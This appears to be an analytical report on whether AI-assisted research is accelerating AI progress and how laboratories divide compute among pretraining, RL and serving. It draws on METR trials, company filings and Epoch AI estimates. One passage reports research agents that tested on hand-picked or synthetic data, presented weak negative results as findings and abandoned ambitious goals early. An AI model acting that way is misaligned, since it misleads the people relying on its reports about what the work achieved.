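METR, which also produced the time-horizon measurements, ran the best-known trial of AI coding tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

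A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report these changes in the time a task took:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
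| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Becker and colleagues consider the new data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do even half their tasks without AI, and some stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the work on which AI saves the most time. Pay also fell from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but the trial can't reliably measure by how much.

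METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems. Participants all tried to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot, and its task was to improve a single number, the kind of work AI does best.

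Faster coding doesn't always mean more finished software. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton in which developers with AI wrote 30% more code but did not complete significantly more software. Reviewing and merging a change took them 10.5 days on average, compared with 7. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* covers another study, which found that coding activity rose by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. AI laboratories may handle this better than most companies, but they also have to check what their agents write.

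Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do a whole research project. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and money for GPUs for each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

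The agents came up with ideas close to those the human authors had pursued, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers failed in nearly all the same ways.

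Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Stronger models have also come out since. But judging whether a result is good enough, or when to start again, gets little attention in environments with automatic checkers, so it may improve more slowly than coding.

### Could the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, which they call a "self-sustaining acceleration". Their test uses the ECI.

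1. Going by past trends, a one-point gain on the ECI requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the same training compute goes 15% further.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more effort should eventually bring about 15% more efficiency.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model one point better raises research effort by at least 15%.

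Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. That is well below the threshold, which would have required a speed-up of nearly 12 times.

At a 9% return, each one-point gain leads to another 0.56 points, which leads to 0.32, and so on, and the total approaches 2.3 points. In this model AI assistance is therefore a multiplier, because it can more than double the effect of other improvements, but progress still slows when growth in staff and compute stops. If the return rose above 15%, each round of gains would be larger than the last, and AI research would be a driver of its own.

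The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only people's work, which is just part of research effort. Greenblatt's formula converts it to a 2.1-fold gain in effort, or about 5% a point. But the return has probably been rising. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, the return on those was 19%, which is above the threshold. A two-year average could easily hide a recent return that high.

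METR's new pilot provides roughly the kind of measurement they asked for. Its 1.8-fold speed-up would meet the 15% standard only if Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 were less than four ECI points apart, and even then only for this kind of task.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not last, because AI may speed up some parts of training and leave others alone. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, and further work on that process can save at most another 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI could accelerate "narrow" abilities, such as optimising code, much more than the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs.

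### Has progress sped up?

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it saw no sustained twofold acceleration. But after eleven weeks of work at the company, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR also said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it, in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

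The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about that.

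Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR also treated informal polls, in which staff claimed speed-ups of up to 12 times, as very weak evidence. The main reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

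Tadepalli disputes METR's 80%. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute would account for part of the gain. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, and labour contributes 55% of the effect. Applied to the 80%, that leaves 44% for AI's own work, and Tadepalli's estimate is also less than half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use a separate part of the budget.

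Whether AI-assisted research is a driver of its own or a multiplier on the others matters for forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5 times each year. If research needs compute in proportion to labour, a laboratory can expand its experiments much faster than that only by taking chips from other uses or other companies.

The writer Ramez Naam raised a broader objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), arguing that AI has raised the level of capability without changing the rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues' figures show how this could happen. If AI doubles research effort once and the gain then stays constant, algorithmic efficiency eventually reaches twice what it would have been. That puts a laboratory about seven and a half months ahead, or 4.5 ECI points, after which progress returns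 to its old pace. Progress stays faster only if AI keeps raising research effort with every new model.

Public scores fit Naam's view quite well. The top ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the trend since 2024. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in pace. But he says the laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and that including them raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

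One year of data can't distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year. A one-time jump of 13.5 points on top of that gives the same total, 28.5 points, as a year at 1.9 times the usual pace. The next year, the index would rise 15 points if the extra gain was a one-time jump, but at least 28.5 if the acceleration lasted.

Optimists expect the acceleration to continue. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he thinks the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, projects from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. These extrapolations assume that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the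 first quarter of it was, but OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' time.

### The loop as a business plan

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October IPO prospectus as making "closing the loop" on AI-assisted research Anthropic's core plan. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. The prospectus also describes compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, which would make little sense if faster research removed the need for more chips.

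This gives Anthropic reasons both to push ahead and to keep its methods secret. Its chief executive called in September for the industry to pace itself, but Mowshowitz notes that in its prospectus the company commits only to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and makes any slowdown depend on industry-wide agreement. McCandlish said parts of METR's report were redacted because details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for other developers.

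## What does the split of compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference reveal?

Anthropic's prospectus also makes it possible to estimate how the company divides the compute it already pays for. This split could be an early sign of where the company expects the next gains, because a laboratory that expects them from RL, pretraining or longer reasoning should move compute there before any new model shows the result.

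The compute budget has two parts, serving users and research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final training runs, which produce the released models, and other work, mainly experiments and generating training data. The final runs consist of pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL).

OpenAI's 2024 compute budget is the best-studied example. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $1.8 billion on serving users and about $5 billion on R&D, including roughly $500 million on final training runs. Serving users therefore took about 26% of compute spending, experiments and other research 66%, and final training runs 7%. RL in those final runs probably took less than 1% of the total. Epoch assumed that training o1 and related models cost 1% to 30% as much as training their base models, which cost far less to train than GPT-4.5.

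Yet reasoning models took the lead in 2024. Some of the 66 cents must have paid for RL experiments, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much. Even an analyst who had seen the company's accounts and the cost of every final run would probably have missed the switch to reasoning models.

### Serving users or doing research

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving compute | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
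| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

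The Anthropic rows come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which calculated them from the prospectus. Anthropic's total bill was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The serving column counts only paying customers. Free use of Claude cost at most another $640 million in 2026, so serving all users took at most 34% of the bill, compared with at most 49% a year earlier.

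OpenAI moved the other way, to a roughly even split between R&D and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its R&D share fell, but its total bill had grown from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, so its R&D spending still rose by more than half. A falling R&D share is therefore weak evidence that a company is losing interest in research.

Anthropic's R&D spending grew 4.9-fold in a year while its total spending grew 3.8-fold, because R&D's share rose from about 52% to 66%. Even if Anthropic stopped serving customers altogether, that share could rise by only another factor of 1.5, so R&D spending can't keep growing faster than total spending for long.

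The two companies' accounts aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic pays for the compute when customers use Claude through Amazon or Google, whereas Microsoft paid for it when customers used OpenAI models through Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the compute Microsoft used for this at up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much would raise OpenAI's serving share in 2025 from about 50% to about 60%.

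### Experiments and final runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI's 10% for final runs was unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, had published their accounts in order to list in Hong Kong, and they also release most of their models. Denain and Wu took a year of each company's R&D compute spending, matched it to the models released over a year that started one quarter later, and converted each model's training FLOP into money:

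cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. For the H800, the Nvidia chip assumed in this estimate, the peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

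Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, a slight underestimate because the R&D total still includes video experiments.

The OpenAI figure is just as rough. Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. The R&D total also includes $2 billion based on Epoch's guess that OpenAI spreads its research compute over two years in its accounts. But even the high figure for GPT-4.5 is only about a quarter of that total, so the main finding still holds.

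Laboratories spend this much on experiments because a failed large run is very expensive. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says a laboratory wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long pretraining run. Companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by copying what works. That would explain a high share at MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three data points are too few to settle the question.

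Final training runs alone can give a misleading picture of whether a lab is scaling up. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

A new driver of AI progress would first use compute in experiments, but no company publishes what its experiments are for. The public figures on RL and pretraining cover only final runs, which use about a tenth of R&D compute.

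### RL against pretraining

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 3.75% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek's R1 | about 20% | Epoch's estimate of FLOP |
| OpenAI's o1 and relatives | 1% to 30% | Epoch's assumption |
| xAI's Grok 4 | about 100% | xAI's chart, as Ord reads it |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | over 100% | Cursor's statement |

The two DeepSeek figures differ by a factor of five. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, the version that went straight from pretraining to RL, which is 3.75% of the hours used to pretrain its base model. Epoch made its estimate before DeepSeek released the chip-hours, so it had to guess the size of the run.

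Based on the GPU hours, Epoch's estimate of 6 × 10²³ operations seems too high. An H800 running at peak speed for 100,000 hours does about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, and real RL runs never get close to peak speed. The two numbers may not cover the same stages, though, since DeepSeek ran more RL to get from R1-Zero to R1.

Reinforcement learning (RL) consists largely of inference, and an RL rollout mostly involves generating text rather than processing a prompt. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models what a chip does when it serves a language model. While the chip processes a prompt, its arithmetic speed is the limit. While it generates an answer, one token at a time, it spends most of its time fetching the model's weights and the stored context from memory, and much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

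Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of peak speed. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and they don't explain the difference. Using the geometric mean of each range, a dollar spent on pretraining buys about two times as many operations as a dollar spent on RL under the main-text assumption, and about seven times as many under the appendix's. R1-Zero's 3.75% of the chip-hours would then account for only 0.5% to 1.6% of the operations.

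Chip-hours and money measure what a laboratory gives up for RL, while most scaling laws use operations. Using 3.75% instead of 20% changes the runway by less than four months.

Epoch AI estimates that the whole Grok 4 run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any run it knows of. If half of that was RL, as xAI's chart suggests, xAI used about 400 times as much RL compute as Epoch estimates for R1, which came out six months earlier. If the chart counted chip-hours instead, RL would have used roughly a seventh to a half as many operations as pretraining. Transformer notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some people blame weaker algorithms. A high ratio of RL to pretraining compute therefore shows that a laboratory relied heavily on RL, but it is weak evidence of whether that worked well.

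Cursor said that the later stages of training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. Since Cursor had scaled RL about 20-fold from the previous version, that version's ratio of RL to pretraining compute was probably around 5%, close to R1's. The ratio rose very fast, but Cursor started from a finished base model and could spend nearly its whole training budget on RL. None of these figures describes a 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

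### The size of the whole budget

Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's fleet had grown about 17-fold in two years. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Forlini (2026) reports $5.6 billion for the previous quarter in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

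When compute grows this fast, a laboratory can easily change direction. Suppose its total compute quadruples in a year while RL's share rises from 10% to 30%. RL compute grows 12-fold, and compute for everything else still grows 3.1-fold. The laboratory can try a new driver of progress without giving up much on the old ones, so a rising share is weaker evidence of its confidence in that driver than it would be if total compute were flat.

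Within a few years, frontier labs may have to take compute from one use to give more to another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would use about 80% of the world's total within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

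Newer chips also shift the balance, even if laboratories don't change how they split their spending. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning long-running use by agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. RL on agent tasks needs the same things, so if its rollouts follow this trend, a laboratory with a constant spending split would see its ratio of rollouts to pretraining compute grow about 1.8-fold every year.

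### Why a share can move for other reasons

The share of Anthropic's compute used to serve customers fell while the company's revenue rose 14-fold. Serving costs rose only 2.3-fold, so it now keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying them, up from 12. Cheaper inference alone could have caused the share to fall. If customers used five times as many tokens and each cost half as much to produce, serving costs would rise 2.5-fold, and the serving share would fall even if Anthropic hadn't chosen to favour research.

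Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute it had. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't expand quickly when demand surges. But it runs its chips as a single pool for all workloads, so it could have moved some from research to paying customers. It kept about two-thirds for R&D, evidently because it expected research to be worth more than the lost sales. The accounts don't show which kind of research the chips were used for.

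The same shortage could push the share the other way at another company. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows about 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies for demand grow about tenfold. A laboratory that needs revenue may give more of its chips to customers. When Anthropic runs short, it buys extra capacity at higher prices, so its spending on serving rises faster than the compute it uses for serving. The split can also change for reasons unrelated to methods. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or half of the computing capacity xAI had at the end of 2025.

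Anthropic also books its own use of Claude as R&D, so some of the rise might come from staff running agents, though probably only a small part in early 2026. If 3,000 employees (an invented number) each used $600 of Claude a day, the median among OpenAI's researchers by late August, half a year's use would cost about $225 million at customer prices, or 4% of Anthropic's R&D compute. If Anthropic's actual cost were 15 cents per dollar of customer price, the share would be under 1%. Agents that run experiments around the clock could use far more, and the accounts would not separate their use from training.

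R&D compute also matters to the dispute about AI-assisted research. In the formula that Tadepalli used, 4.9 times the research compute would double the pace of software progress with no extra labour, which is about the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic. But Anthropic's total compute bill had already grown 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, and some growth is probably necessary just to keep progress steady as improvements get harder to find. Only growth beyond that earlier rate could explain an acceleration.

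### What each candidate would do to the budget

| Candidate | Expected shift | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| More environments and longer tasks | RL takes more of the final runs | Building on another company's base model |
| Larger pretraining runs | Final runs take more of R&D, and RL's ratio falls | One very large run in a quiet year |
| Synthetic data | More R&D compute outside final runs | Almost any experiment |
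| Deployment experience | Training continues after release, and users' sessions replace some rollouts | Routine tuning of a product |
| Continual learning in the weights | Training cost grows with the number of customers | Selling custom models |
| Long contexts | Serving cost per task rises | Longer reasoning |
| Video and robot data | Separate final runs, or larger pretraining runs | A successful video product |
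| AI-assisted research | R&D grows and final runs shrink as a share of it | More experiments by people |
| Inference scaling | Serving takes more, and compute per task rises | More users |

Several of these shifts would be hard to see even with full accounts. Synthetic data can take little compute to make. At the rate Niklaus and colleagues achieved with a small rewriting model, 10 trillion tokens would take about 300,000 GPU-hours, roughly a ninth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. Environments add more to spending than to compute, and a few million dollars for website clones would be hard to notice in a budget of billions. Deployment experience could even make RL appear to use less compute, because a Cursor user's session has already been counted as inference when it becomes training data.

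Larger pretraining runs would show up most clearly in the compute split. If OpenAI's final runs rose from 10% to 30% of R&D compute spending, hardly anything else in the table could explain the increase, except a video model large enough to affect the share, as at MiniMax. Continual learning in the weights would also become visible eventually, because training costs could then rise with the number of customers. Today they depend mainly on how many models a company builds.

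Inference scaling and popularity are harder to tell apart, because both increase the compute used for serving. Suppose that compute triples in a year. If the number of tasks also triples, users are doing more with the same method. If the number of tasks stays flat, each task uses three times as much compute on average, as we would expect if longer reasoning were driving the gains. The companies publish revenue and total compute, but not the number of tasks.

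Timing limits what these splits can reveal. Denain and Wu assume that companies spend the compute for a model about a quarter before releasing it. Anthropic's figures for the six months to June became public in late October, by which time it had probably released most of the models trained with that compute. OpenAI's breakdown for 2024 depended on leaked documents that included projections for the final quarter. Half-yearly figures would also barely show a change as quick as OpenAI's in August, when it moved most of the RL compute for its Astra-class models to other work within a week.

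## Which other early signs would show that one candidate is taking over?

Company accounts come out months late and don't show what the experiments were for. Other evidence reaches the public sooner, including a new model's strengths, how its developer releases and prices it, the developer's job listings, and its researchers' papers. The table lists what would probably appear first if each candidate were taking over. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends.

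| Candidate | First visible sign | What else could produce it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environments and longer tasks | Scores rise fastest on work that a program can check and a laboratory can copy | Other tests have little room left to rise | Partly present: top models fall short on real office work, but freelance projects have improved too |
| Larger pretraining runs | Better knowledge with little reasoning, and a much later knowledge cutoff | Web search, or new text added late in training | Unclear: outsiders can't switch off reasoning in OpenAI's best models |
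| Synthetic data | A model that reasons well before any RL | Ordinary text that contains more worked solutions | Visible in open models, hidden elsewhere |
| Deployment experience | Scores rise while the model's name stays the same | New software around the model | Modest gains at Cursor, on its own measures |
| Continual learning in the weights | A model stays better at one customer's work after somebody deletes its notes | Leftover text in a database | Small experiments and new start-ups |
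| Long contexts | Waiting time grows only in proportion to context length | Faster chips | Nearly true of some Claude models, not of GPT-5.6 |
| Video and robot data | Models misread screens and pictures less often | Practice on cloned websites | Clear gains on robots only |
| AI-assisted research | More progress a month without a matching rise in compute | A one-time jump | Disputed |
| Inference scaling | More tokens or agents per task | A wasteful model | Fewer tokens on some ordinary tasks, over 1,000 agents on showpiece projects |

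### Where the scores rise

If environments are driving progress, scores should rise fastest where a laboratory can copy the task and check the result. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher who used to think large-scale RL was the last missing piece, believes the tests hide how narrow such gains are. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his argument that researchers build training tasks for the skills they want, then test the model on similar tasks. Detecting a narrow gain therefore takes a test that is hard to turn into an environment.

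The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close. It tests AI on paid freelance projects, such as architecture, video and audio work, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best score at release was 2.5%, the figure Scale AI quoted in its talk. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

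The newer models also had better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around the model), so part of the rise from 2.5% isn't due to the models. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more informative if both had the same scaffolding. It suggests that recent gains extend well beyond work that a program can grade, although either skills carried over from environments or a better base model could explain that.

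Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November. According to the summary in its *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. This is consistent with gains being concentrated in tasks that can be checked, but one round of testing can't show whether the gap between those tasks and other work is growing.

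A profile can also look uneven because some benchmarks are easier than others. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 62% on one test raises it from 95% to only 97% on an easier one. Someone comparing 12 points with 2 would wrongly think the model had specialised. Comparing gains on the underlying scale avoids this mistake.

For pretraining, the cleanest test would be to switch reasoning off and compare a new model's answers with its predecessor's. OpenAI's interface no longer allows this for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning effort settings from low to max, with no off setting, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that the newer model rejects requests that set reasoning effort to none.

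Outsiders could still use tests on which reasoning barely helps, such as creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. A sudden rise in scores on those tests would point towards pretraining as the cause. The tester would have to block web search first, because a model that looks up an answer can appear to have known it.

If a model kept learning after release, its benchmark scores would rise while its name stayed the same. Suppose it starts at 60% and gains half a point a week, or 6 points in twelve weeks. On a benchmark with 100 questions, chance typically moves the difference between two separate runs by about 7 points, so the gain would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the difference by only about 2 points, so the gain would be clear. Each test would need new questions, because a model that learns from its users would also learn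 from the people testing it.

### One pair of releases in detail

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are convenient to compare because OpenAI released them about eleven weeks apart. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the second release to 17 November 2026.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | 30 April 2026 | 18 May 2026 |
| Context window, tokens | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
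| Longest answer, tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| New input, per million tokens | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Output, per million tokens | $50.00 | $40.00 |

Cached input is text that the model has recently processed and the customer sends again, which agents do at almost every step.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports the company's own results. The new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work at the command line. On both tests, it cost less than a third as much as before.

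Most prices fell by 20% and the price of cached input fell by 60%. If the model used as many tokens as before, the bill would fall to between 40% and 80% of its old level, depending on how much of it was cached input. OpenAI reports that the bill fell to below 33% of its old level, so token use, valued at the old prices, must have fallen by at least 17%, or by at least 58% if almost none of the bill was cached input. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article from a Russian technology site, reports 22% fewer output tokens on GDPval v2, a test of professional documents.

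So longer reasoning probably didn't produce these gains. The pair doesn't support a firmer conclusion, and even this one depends on OpenAI's choice of tests and of reasoning effort for each model.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI changed the base model. The cutoff moved by only 18 days, while the directory Sulat lists a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5 Pro, five months before GPT-6 Astra's. The small shift and identical limits suggest that OpenAI kept the same base and added some newer text late in training.

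The dates don't rule out a new base model, though. If its training run had started on 18 May and lasted as long as Epoch estimates GPT-4.5's did, it would have ended between mid-August and the end of October, leaving 18 to 93 days for RL and testing.

The pair looks most like another round of late-stage training on the same or nearly the same base, which would mean that the present driver is continuing. Better RL can teach a model to solve a task in fewer steps as well as to solve harder ones. A new architecture could have a similar effect. Tworek's co-founder Rohan Anil regards chains of thought as a patch for models that have too few layers, because each extra token gives the model another round of calculation. A model that could do more calculation per token would need fewer tokens, and outsiders could easily mistake it for a model with better pretraining.

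OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the first time one of its public models has received it, according to InfoCity. The rating concerns what the model could do to speed up AI development, so it doesn't measure whether development has sped up.

### Prices, waiting times and effort

Prices alone are a poor sign because companies set them in response to competitors. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and both cost $8 for input and $40 for output. Anthropic also says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models generate text up to 30% faster than their predecessors. A smaller model, newer chips or better software could each explain the speedup.

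The time between releases is almost as ambiguous. A company that improves its model by 6 points every six months can release the gain all at once or as 2 points every two months. Shorter intervals would be evidence for AI-assisted research only if the gains per release didn't shrink proportionally, and even then more compute might be the cause.

Effort per task is a better sign when it is reported with the score. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes a task and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes. The times come from simulations, but they fell by almost half as the score rose. Inference scaling would instead raise the score by using more time.

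Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a showpiece project in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a prototype operating system. If 1,000 of them had worked throughout, the total would be 192,000 agent-hours. A public average for tokens per task would not reveal such a project, so a forecaster should track both the effort on a fixed test and the largest effort that still produces something useful.

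For long contexts, the sign to watch is how the wait before a model starts answering grows with context length. Epoch AI found that this wait grew with the square of the length for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. If both patterns gave the same wait at 1 million tokens, the squared pattern would give a wait 44 times as long as the proportional one for the three years of work in the earlier example. These measurements don't prove that Anthropic has a new design, because at moderate lengths the parts of the calculation that grow in proportion to length can outweigh the rest.

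### Hiring, purchases and departures

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines the open roles at the leading laboratories in early March 2026. Anthropic was hiring for its Environment Scaling team, which builds RL environments and manages vendors, and its Universes team, which builds very realistic settings for long agent tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers for a Synthetic RL team that works on self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback. OpenAI also had seven robotics roles, and Google DeepMind had nine. Denain and Hutcheson mention no team for continual learning.

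So the wording of the listings favours environments and longer tasks. The number of listings in each area is much less useful. OpenAI's 21 roles in chip development made up 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 in all. Research made up 7%, or about 50. If OpenAI started a continual-learning team with five openings, research's share would rise to 7.7%, an increase that ordinary turnover could easily hide.

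Research's share of job listings can also fall while research grows. At Anthropic, sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of open listings in a year, leaving a smaller share for everything else. Listings don't show how many people a company will hire, or whether it has moved existing staff to a new project.

Old job listings cause another kind of false alarm. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, reported in August 2026 that an opening for a software engineer in data acquisition had been up for 2.9 years. The listing is older than o1, but anyone who came across it this year might mistake it for evidence of a new search for training text.

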